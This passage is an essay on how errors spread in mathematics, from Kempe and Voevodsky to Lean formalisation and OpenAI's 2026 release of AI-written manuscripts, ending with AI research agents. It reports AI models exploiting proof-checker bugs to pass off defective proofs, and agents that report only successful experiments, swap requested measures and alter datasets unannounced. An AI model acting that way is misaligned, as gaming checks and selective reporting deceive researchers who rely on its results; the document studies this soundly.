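A mathematical proof either works or it doesn't, whereas the estimated size of a psychological effect can shrink gradually as experiments get larger. If a lemma, an intermediate result used to prove a larger one, is false, every proof that uses it fails. A proof that cites an earlier theorem nearly always depends on it, so one false result could do more damage in mathematics than in any other field. Mathematicians have relied on false lemmas for years at a time, but in the best-known cases most of the results they built on them turned out to be true.

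### Kempe's four colours and the Italian geometers

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe, a barrister and amateur mathematician, published a proof in 1879.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with the fewest countries. A map with v countries (three or more) has at most 3v − 6 pairs of neighbours. If every country had six or more neighbours, there would be at least 3v pairs, so some country has five or fewer. Without that country, the map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough. If the removed country's neighbours use only three colours, it can take the fourth.

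Suppose instead that the country has four neighbours, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in that order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of all the countries that can be reached from it through red and green countries alone. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it makes red available for the country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the yellow neighbour from the blue one. The chain of yellow and blue countries that starts at the yellow neighbour then cannot reach the blue one, so swapping yellow and blue along it makes yellow available.

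When a country had five neighbours, Kempe's proof sometimes required two colour swaps at once. Each swap works alone, but in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which making both leaves two neighbouring countries with the same colour. Robin Whitty of Theorem of the Day calls Kempe's proof "perhaps the most famous mathematical error in history".

The error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went undetected for eleven years. Sipka says in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that mathematicians had accepted the proof by then. But they had not built much on it. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* mentions two papers by the physicist P. G. Tait, which contained clever ideas and basic errors of their own. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so with a computer. Their proof still used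 Kempe's strategy and his chains.

The errors of the Italian school of algebraic geometry were a harder problem because they affected a whole subject. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They relied on geometric intuition and often reasoned about the typical case without ruling out exceptions. Much of their work was right, including most of their classification of surfaces, which later mathematicians proved again with more rigorous methods.

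Some of Severi's claims were false. In 1934 he claimed that a group describing how sets of points can move on a surface always has finite dimension, but David Mumford proved in 1968 that its dimension is infinite for many surfaces. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, a type of sharp point, but Wolf Barth later found one with 65. Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry before geometers could tell which old theorems they could rely on.

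### Voevodsky's lemma

Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. According to Grayson (2018), in *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*, he won it for his work on motivic cohomology and the Milnor conjecture. Motivic cohomology adapts tools that topologists use on ordinary shapes to shapes defined by polynomial equations.

In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Voevodsky (2014) described how often proofs in this field had failed. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper, but Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. The new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. It did not become public until 1993 and took many more years to be accepted.

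Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper that Voevodsky had written in 1992 and 1993. A key lemma in that paper was also wrong. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky gave lectures on it while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky found the mistake only during these lectures, about seven years after he had made it.

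He could not save the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker and more complicated version that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

### The paper with Kapranov

Voevodsky's other error was in a 1991 paper with Mikhail Kapranov. Two spaces have the same homotopy type if, roughly, one can be stretched or squashed into the other. Alexander Grothendieck had proposed describing homotopy types with ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures made of points, paths between points, paths between paths, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to have proved that this could be done with "strict" ∞-groupoids, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly.

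In October 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that the claim could not be true. The main reason is a short calculation. Take two paths between paths, a and b, that both start and end at the path that stays still. There are two ways to combine them: one after the other, a ∘ b, or side by side, a · b. Let e be the one that changes nothing. In a strict structure (a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d), so

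a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a

In a strict structure, the order of a and b therefore makes no difference. On an ordinary sphere, a · b can be turned into b · a only by moving a and b around each other, and the direction matters. A strict structure loses that information. Simpson proved that no strict 3-groupoid can reproduce the sphere even up to dimension three, under any reasonable way of turning groupoids into spaces.

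Simpson had refuted the result without finding the faulty step. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky remained sure of the paper until the autumn of 2013. He later explained the delay by saying that nobody could tell whether the mistake was in his paper or in Simpson's, and that people stopped using the result but did not challenge him and Kapranov because they had strong reputations.

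Other specialists accepted Simpson's refutation earlier. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treated it as established, but *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) said that the location of the mistake was still unclear. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 and gave a counterexample to that sentence. He also proved a version of the first half of the paper. The error was detected after seven years, but Voevodsky took 22 years to accept it, and 29 years passed before anyone located it with confidence. The main claim could not be repaired, though topologists have since found less strict structures that do describe all homotopy types.

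### The faulty lemma on divided powers

Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, leads a project to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In late 2024 he described how the project had found a faulty lemma in a 1965 paper by the French mathematician Norbert Roby, almost sixty years after its publication.

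Roby's paper was about divided powers. Many calculations need xⁿ/n!, but some number systems do not allow division by n!. Divided powers are functions that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n! without any division. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) explain in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* that Pierre Berthelot used them to develop crystalline cohomology. Andrew Wiles and his collaborators used crystalline cohomology and related theories, among other tools, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

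Roby had already shown what happens to his construction when one enlarges the number system from R to S. If M is the starting object, Γ the construction and S ⊗ the operation of enlarging, the correct rule is

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M)

In the proof of Lemma 8, he misquoted his own theorem, leaving out the second "S ⊗" so that the right-hand side read Γ_S(M). He then used this incorrect rule to build the structure whose existence he was trying to prove.

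A later book by Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketches a sound argument along the same lines, so the theorem still holds. In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández call the original proof "slightly inaccurate". They also say that most geometers treat these constructions as black boxes and that the full details take more than 100 pages, which may be why the error went unnoticed for so long.

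### Whether errors can usually be repaired

Many mathematicians think errors like these do little lasting harm. They say experts believe a theorem partly because it fits the known examples, agrees with results reached by other routes and makes sense to them. A false theorem should soon contradict something they already know. If the theorem is true and only its proof is faulty, somebody can find a correct proof.

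The cases of Kempe, Bloch, Roby and Voevodsky's motivic lemma support this view, and so does that of Wiles. He announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, he worked on the gap for a year, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, before fixing it with an approach he had discarded earlier.

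The claims by Severi and by Kapranov and Voevodsky were false, so no better proof could save them. Voevodsky gave another example in a 2014 talk. Mark Spivakovsky had announced a proof of the resolution of singularities conjecture, and mathematicians believed it for several years before finding a mistake. At the time of the talk, nobody had repaired the proof and the conjecture was open again.

Testing a result by its consequences can also miss errors. It could not have exposed the motivic lemma, because every application needed only a weaker statement that was true. A false lemma like this does no harm until somebody uses the false part, and then there is no warning. Simpson's argument was a successful test of this kind, but it showed only that two papers disagreed, and Voevodsky was still defending the wrong one fifteen years later.

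The famous cases probably also make repair look easier than it is. Mathematicians worked hard on the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem because they cared about them. If an obscure theorem has a broken proof, perhaps nobody will look for the error or try to fix it. Nobody has checked a random sample of published theorems in enough detail to say how often errors can be repaired. Most errors in the proofs of central theorems, which many people use and understand, are probably repairable, but there is little evidence either way about other theorems.

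### How Lean keeps track of gaps

The mistake in Voevodsky's motivic paper frightened him, and around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, but couldn't find one. By 2014 he was using such a program for his own mathematics and no longer worried constantly about mistakes.

Lean is a widely used proof assistant. The user writes a statement in Lean's formal language and then a proof, often with the help of automatic search procedures or an AI model. Lean turns the result into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks that each step follows from the ones before. Mistakes by the search procedures or the AI model do no harm, because the kernel rejects a proof with a bad step. Users have to trust the kernel, which is easier to inspect because it is small.

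A proof in Lean can cite an earlier theorem only in the exact form that Lean accepted. Lean would have rejected Roby's mistaken step immediately, because his earlier theorem did not provide the rule he tried to use.

Lean also lets users leave gaps. If they write "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean issues a warning and carries on as if the theorem were proved. This is useful in large projects, where people want to work on later steps before the earlier ones are finished. Here is a short example:

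```lean
theorem shaky (n : Nat) : n * n = n := by
  sorry

theorem built_on_it : 3 * 3 = 3 := shaky 3

theorem further : 3 = 3 * 3 := built_on_it.symm

#print axioms further
-- 'further' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The first theorem states that every whole number equals its square, which is false, and has "sorry" in place of a proof. The second applies the first to the number 3, and the third swaps the two sides of the resulting equation. The third theorem does not mention the first, but the last command traces everything the third depends on and reports sorryAx, Lean's internal name for the gap. If the three theorems were in separate journal papers, a reader would have to follow the references from the third back through the second to the first.

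The axiom listing for a finished Lean proof should show no sorryAx and at most three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound, which are ordinary assumptions of modern mathematics. Any other axiom the proof uses also appears by name. For example, when Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández published their divided-power construction in 2025, they still assumed one of Roby's propositions as an axiom. That axiom will be listed for anything they prove from it until they replace it with a proof.

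Lean also makes repairs easier to plan. If a user replaces a false lemma with a weaker one, Lean rechecks the later proofs and reports which ones fail. Voevodsky had to show by hand that his weaker lemma was enough for every application.

In the largest test so far, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude model had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that the proof contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

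### Errors that formalisation has exposed

Formalisation means rewriting a statement and its proof so that a proof assistant can check them, and it often turns up mistakes that human readers missed. In the talk abstract *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) says that one unexpected result of his project was finding holes in some old mathematics.

Formalisation has also found errors in more recent papers. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, formalised the main results of a paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan without AI assistance. He found many errors and omissions in the proof and dealt with all of them in the Lean version. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that formalised four theorems related to work by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham. The system found a gap in the published proof, in the step on which the general theorem mainly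 depends. Most of the repairs in that run, however, corrected mistakes in the agents' own plan, including an estimate that amounted to 1 ≤ 0.

AI systems reviewed a draft of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) several times and found no gaps in the arguments for two of the cases. The author then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper. Within about a day the formalisation had exposed gaps in both cases, and the model repaired them. The reviews were independent of one another, but they all missed the same gaps, so their agreement was weak evidence that the arguments were complete.

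We cannot estimate from these examples how common such errors are, because people choose which papers to formalise and are more likely to write about a formalisation that found an error. In most of these cases the person or system that formalised the proof also repaired it, which fits the optimistic view of mathematical errors.

### What a proof assistant cannot catch

Proof assistants can have bugs. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a very short proof of the theorem. The proof used a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a function that extracts part of a string and the compiled code for that function. For an extremely large starting position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Together, these results proved that an empty string equals a non-empty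 one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

The fault lay outside the kernel, in the use of native_decide, an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well. The axiom listing for the false theorem showed an extra axiom with that name, but a reader who looked only for Lean's mark of approval would have missed it. The Lean developers finished fixing the problem five days after the report. Kernel bugs are more serious because the listing does not reveal them. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) says that AI models have found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers that let them pass off defective proofs as correct. The usual defence is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The paper still argues that mathematicians who publish AI-written proofs should supply a formalisation.

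A kernel also does not check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. *Maestro* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing Lean proofs, reports that the system proved 22 benchmark problems false as stated. One was a Lean version of a Putnam competition problem, which is to prove that if f(x) is an infinite sum of powers of x with coefficients of 0 or 1, and f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version contained "f 1/2", which Lean interprets as f(1) divided by 2. The sum grows without limit at x = 1, and Lean assigns such sums the value 0 by convention, so the formal statement to prove was that 0 is irrational.

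That mistake came to light because the statement was false. If a mistranslated statement happens to be true, Lean will accept a proof of it, and readers may believe that the original problem has been solved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems written in Lean, lists other ways a Lean statement can differ from the intended problem. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Authors may leave out conditions that experts take for granted. Some problems were already wrong on paper because one author had introduced a typo when copying the statement from another. In the equidistribution paper, the first Lean version of the main theorem relied on extra assumptions that were not in the paper. This was discovered only when somebody compared the Lean statements with the manuscript.

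Definitions can go wrong in the same way. If a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, every theorem about such objects is true but useless. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* reports various issues, since fixed, with the original implementation of number theory in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics.

The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem itself, because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version matches the one in Mathlib. A badly chosen definition within the proof cannot make the final theorem false, because the kernel has checked every step from there to the end. It can still make an intermediate theorem mean something different from what its name suggests. Buzzard says AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to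 build on, but anyone who reuses one of the 29,500 intermediate theorems elsewhere should first read the definitions it uses.

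## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error made by an AI model had undermined all three. This is probably the clearest recorded case of an error passing from one AI-produced result to others. The error was public for less than a day, whereas a similar one, Roby's misquoted theorem, went unnoticed for almost sixty years.

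### What OpenAI published

The manuscripts came from an evaluation of an unreleased internal OpenAI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the published results into 372 families. A family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. If the proof of a main result fails and nobody can replace it, the consequences fail too. An alternative proof can still establish the main result, but the same model wrote both proofs and may have made the same mistake in each.

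OpenAI said that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

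Some of the claims concern famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Computer scientists have shown that many problems are hard to solve even approximately if this conjecture is true. These theorems state the conjecture as an assumption, so a faulty proof would not affect them unless later researchers relied on it and dropped the assumption.

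OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean formalisation might contain mistakes, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

### The sign error

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the withdrawals on 8 October. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, so the first contained a primary error and the other two contained inherited errors.

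News reports describe the mistake only as a sign error, but an invented example shows how a sign error can invalidate a proof. Suppose a proof has to show that a quantity is less than 1. The model calculates that the quantity is 0.9 plus a correction of size at most 0.2, and treats the correction as negative. The quantity then lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so the proof works. If the correction is actually positive, the quantity could be as high as 1.1. It might still be less than 1, but the proof no longer shows that.

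Now suppose the proof was part of a construction, which builds a mathematical object and shows that it has some useful property. Two other papers start from that object and use the property. Every later step in those papers may be correct, so a reader who checked only those steps would find no error, but the papers' results are unproven because they depend on a construction that has not been established.

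OpenAI put a notice in each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a correction to one outdated citation. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn or changed 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. Some of the revisions only made the text clearer, and the three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so the 2.4% is not an error rate.

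### Who found the error, and how much OpenAI had verified

Sources disagree about who found the error. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, says that experts detected the error, and Mint, an Indian newspaper, gives both versions in one article. OpenAI's account fits the other facts slightly better. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts at the same time, even fixing an old citation, which suggests that someone went through the whole collection, and outsiders had had less than a day to read it. But an outside expert could have reported the sign error first and prompted the audit.

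Early publication helped to expose the error if an outsider found it, but if OpenAI's own audit found it within a day, the company could have done that audit before publishing.

Reports also differ on how many results were verified. Infobae and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* say that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. According to Fakti, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results had been released without full verification. The 42% figure would leave 58% without a formalisation, so the representative may have been rounding, counting different things or including other kinds of check.

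If each family has one main result, the 42% figure leaves about 216 main results without a formalisation. If each of these had a 95% chance of being correct, about 11 would be wrong, and at 90% about 22 would be. Nobody knows the real percentage. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

*Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reported that 719 manuscripts were still public on 29 October and that fewer than half had a main result checked in Lean. OpenAI had apparently withdrawn nothing more in three weeks, but this is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because specialists had probably read few of them closely. According to another Infobae article, Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally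 verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even going through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming.

### First Proof

In February 2026, an exercise called First Proof had shown how unreliable confident AI proofs could be. Eleven mathematicians set ten research-level lemmas and kept their own proofs secret until the deadline. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten in the organisers' own tests, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

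OpenAI also entered, using a newer internal model and feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues thought six of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, gave that rating to at least five. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI had come to believe that its attempt at the second problem was wrong.

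Six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI's models have improved since February. Still, even after consulting experts, the company's researchers thought an incorrect proof was likely to be correct. The organisers' own solutions also made mistakes easier to find. The October manuscripts contain claimed solutions to open problems, so reviewers have no known proofs to compare them with.

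### The August proofs and the reversed condition

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results obtained with an internal version of its Astra model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that the model had formalised every argument in Lean and that the company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. The Lean files contained no "sorry" placeholders, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

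One of the ten results concerns quantum parallel repetition, in which two players who share a quantum system but cannot communicate play many copies of a game at once. According to the theorem, if they cannot be sure of winning one copy, their chance of winning all of them shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. A preprint audit later in August found a reversed condition in OpenAI's proof.

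Yuen, a specialist who proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* soon after the release that he had been too busy to read an advance copy. He presumed that the proof was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean formalisation. He may well be right about the theorem, since a reversed condition in a written proof doesn't make the theorem false or a separate Lean proof of it unsound.

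A Lean proof can differ greatly from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a Lean proof with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean version, provided it states the problem correctly. But anyone who borrows a lemma from the paper is relying on text that Lean has not checked.

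Researchers are already building on AI-produced mathematics. OpenAI's August announcement lists five papers by other researchers that followed its May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Some may use only the disproof's methods and not depend on its result, but five papers in about three months is quick for mathematics.

### What mathematicians objected to

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that the sign error had spread to several manuscripts, and he expects people to find more errors. He told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean. This would have delayed more than half of the main results. It would probably have kept out the sign error, though only if the Lean proof used the same argument as the manuscript.

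The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It described publishing more than 700 files at once as a show of power rather than of scholarship, and objected to human checking starting only after a huge amount of machine-written text has appeared. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the ones he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

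Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, of which the company says there are thousands. Leaving them out creates the same difficulty as publication bias. Without the failed attempts, outsiders cannot tell whether the model usually reports failure when it cannot solve a problem or writes a wrong proof that somebody then has to filter out.

An independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI consulted the panel but did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget says the panel confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia reports that the panel has not endorsed them.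 The second account is more plausible because the panel's published advice was about how to release results.

An unchecked proof can also affect people who never cite it. Bañuelos describes young mathematicians who don't know whether to continue with a problem that OpenAI claims to have solved. If they stop and the proof turns out to be wrong, they will have given up their project because of an error that never entered their papers. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, says the release has already undermined young researchers' programmes. He is in a dispute with OpenAI over Navier-Stokes, and Bañuelos notes that his charge is unproven.

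OpenAI says it welcomes review and will withdraw any manuscript it cannot fix. Dan Roberts, a research lead at the company, said it would keep adding formalisations and corrections to the repository. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops on the results and, in future releases, to provide better explanations, citations and descriptions of how proofs depend on one another.

Later that month the company took the opposite approach with a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It announced the result but kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians criticised this secrecy too. Keeping the proof private prevents other researchers from building on any mistake in it, but it also means that only the chosen group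 can find one.

### Whether a one-day lag is a success

The withdrawals compare well with the earlier cases. Geoffrey Chang's inverted protein structures went undetected for five years, and the altered images in the Aβ∗56 paper went undetected for sixteen. OpenAI withdrew the faulty manuscript and the two that depended on it together, whereas fifteen years after Joachim Boldt was exposed, journals were still retracting reviews that relied on his trials. OpenAI's repository keeps earlier versions and a history of corrections, so readers can see what changed. On this evidence, publishing all the manuscripts in one place made the error easier to contain.

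A detection lag can be measured only for errors that somebody has found. Three weeks after the release, no known error in it could have a lag longer than three weeks, even if others were to go unnoticed for decades. The errors found first are also likely to be the easiest to spot. The lag is counted from publication, but OpenAI had said in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, so the faulty argument may have existed inside the company for weeks before the release.

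The error was easy to contain partly because OpenAI controlled all three manuscripts and nobody else had had much time to use them. OpenAI cannot withdraw other people's papers. If an outside mathematician had built on the faulty construction, OpenAI's notice would have helped only if that mathematician, or a reader of the later paper, had seen it in the repository.

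## AI research agents working from an unreliable literature

The faulty construction in OpenAI's manuscripts and the two papers that relied on it all came from one model. Research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps with little human direction, can also pick up errors from work people have published. Developers train the underlying language model on the scientific literature, and the agent searches that literature while it works. The agent can also add its own errors when it runs experiments and writes them up.

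### How an agent could amplify publication bias

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that agents could spread the bias of the published record faster than scientists can correct it. Chauhan starts from a "null result gap", the share of published claims that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% for the first share and, for the second, the 36% of results that were significant again in the 2015 replication project, which gives a gap of 0.56. That is probably too large, because a true finding can fail to replicate.

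An agent could widen the gap at three stages. Its search may favour positive papers, because researchers often leave null results out of titles and abstracts. The language model may then turn mixed evidence into a tidy story, and an automated reviewer may prefer ideas that sound confident and new. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these multipliers after looking at studies of similar biases, and did not measure them in a working agent. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, which excludes an agent that reduces the bias, for instance by searching for failed replications. The 2.18 figure illustrates how small biases can compound, but it is not an estimate for any real system.

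In Chauhan's main example, someone asks an agent in 2026 to propose ways of improving self-control. The agent searches the older literature and finds the original ego-depletion experiments, many follow-ups, and reviews that treat the effect as established. If the search misses the large replications that found little or no effect, the agent can write a plausible proposal based on ego depletion, and an automated reviewer can give it a high score for novelty and well-supported claims. The agent has invented nothing, but the proposal relies on an effect that may be close to zero.

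This is a thought experiment, and the evidence for its steps varies. Publication bias is well documented. For the writing stage, Chauhan cites a study in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of summaries, and were nearly five times as likely as human writers to do so. But it is a guess that an agent would miss the failed replications of ego depletion, which are famous and should turn up in a competent search for the term. The argument is stronger for a finding like Aβ∗56, because no search could have found the failed replications that went unpublished.

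Chauhan also predicts that agents will cite one another's output as if it were independent evidence. If three AI-written papers repeat one study's claim, a reader might count four studies in its favour when there is only one. Chauhan accepts that there is no direct evidence yet of agents making repeated claims look replicated. The OpenAI withdrawals are the closest case, but nobody had presented those manuscripts as confirming one another.

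### Retracted papers in AI systems' answers

Konradin Metze, of the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. Fifty of the publications were Joachim Boldt's most cited retracted papers, fifty were his most cited unretracted papers, and 32 were by other researchers named J. Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly identified almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers as retracted.

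False alarms were four times as common for Boldt as for his namesakes, which suggests that the chatbots relied partly on his reputation. Some of the alarms about Boldt may since have become correct, because journals have continued to retract his work. When the team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, the chatbots now described some papers as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such answers useless. The team tested 2025 versions of chatbots including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, so newer versions may do better.

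Models without internet access do worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of them as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. When a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason for it. Part of this failure is unavoidable, since a model's training data cannot include later retractions. The models rarely raised false alarms, with only 55 among 34,070 unretracted articles.

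Tools that search the literature can also fail to answer questions about retracted papers correctly. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked five questions about each paper, from an overview of its topic to the reason for its retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers, and Claude 3.5 did so for seven. None of the three tools designed for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) answered all five correctly for any paper.

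The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong. The topic overviews matter more for research agents, because an agent new to a subject would start with something similar. The three research tools included the retracted paper without a warning in six to eight of the 15 overviews, compared with two to six for the general chatbots.

A low count of answers based on retracted papers can also be misleading. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based only one. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers partly because it failed to find them.

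Developers can prevent AI research tools from citing many retracted papers. According to an MIT Technology Review article quoted on the blog beSpacific, the tool Consensus used 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch's database, and in a later test the tool cited five of the 21. Even complete retraction data would not protect an agent from the many faulty papers that journals have never withdrawn.

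### Errors that AI systems add

The literature now also contains references to papers that don't exist. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences.

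GPTZero's staff checked each flagged citation by hand, but the company benefits from finding them. The count also does not separate citations that a paper's conclusions depend on from background ones, so it does not show how many conclusions are in doubt. Reviewers often did not look up the references, so they would probably also fail to notice when a cited paper is real but has been retracted.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied how agents run experiments. They tested two systems that can carry out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To make sure that the systems could not have seen the answers in training, they invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. They then looked for four kinds of bad practice:

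| Suspected practice | What the systems did |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Tended to pick benchmarks with strong published results, or the first few on the list |
| Using test data in training | Did not do this, but sometimes made up or cut down datasets without saying so in the paper |
| Choosing flattering measures of success | No sign of deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices, including replacing the measure the user had asked for |
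| Reporting only the experiments that did well on the test | Both systems did this |

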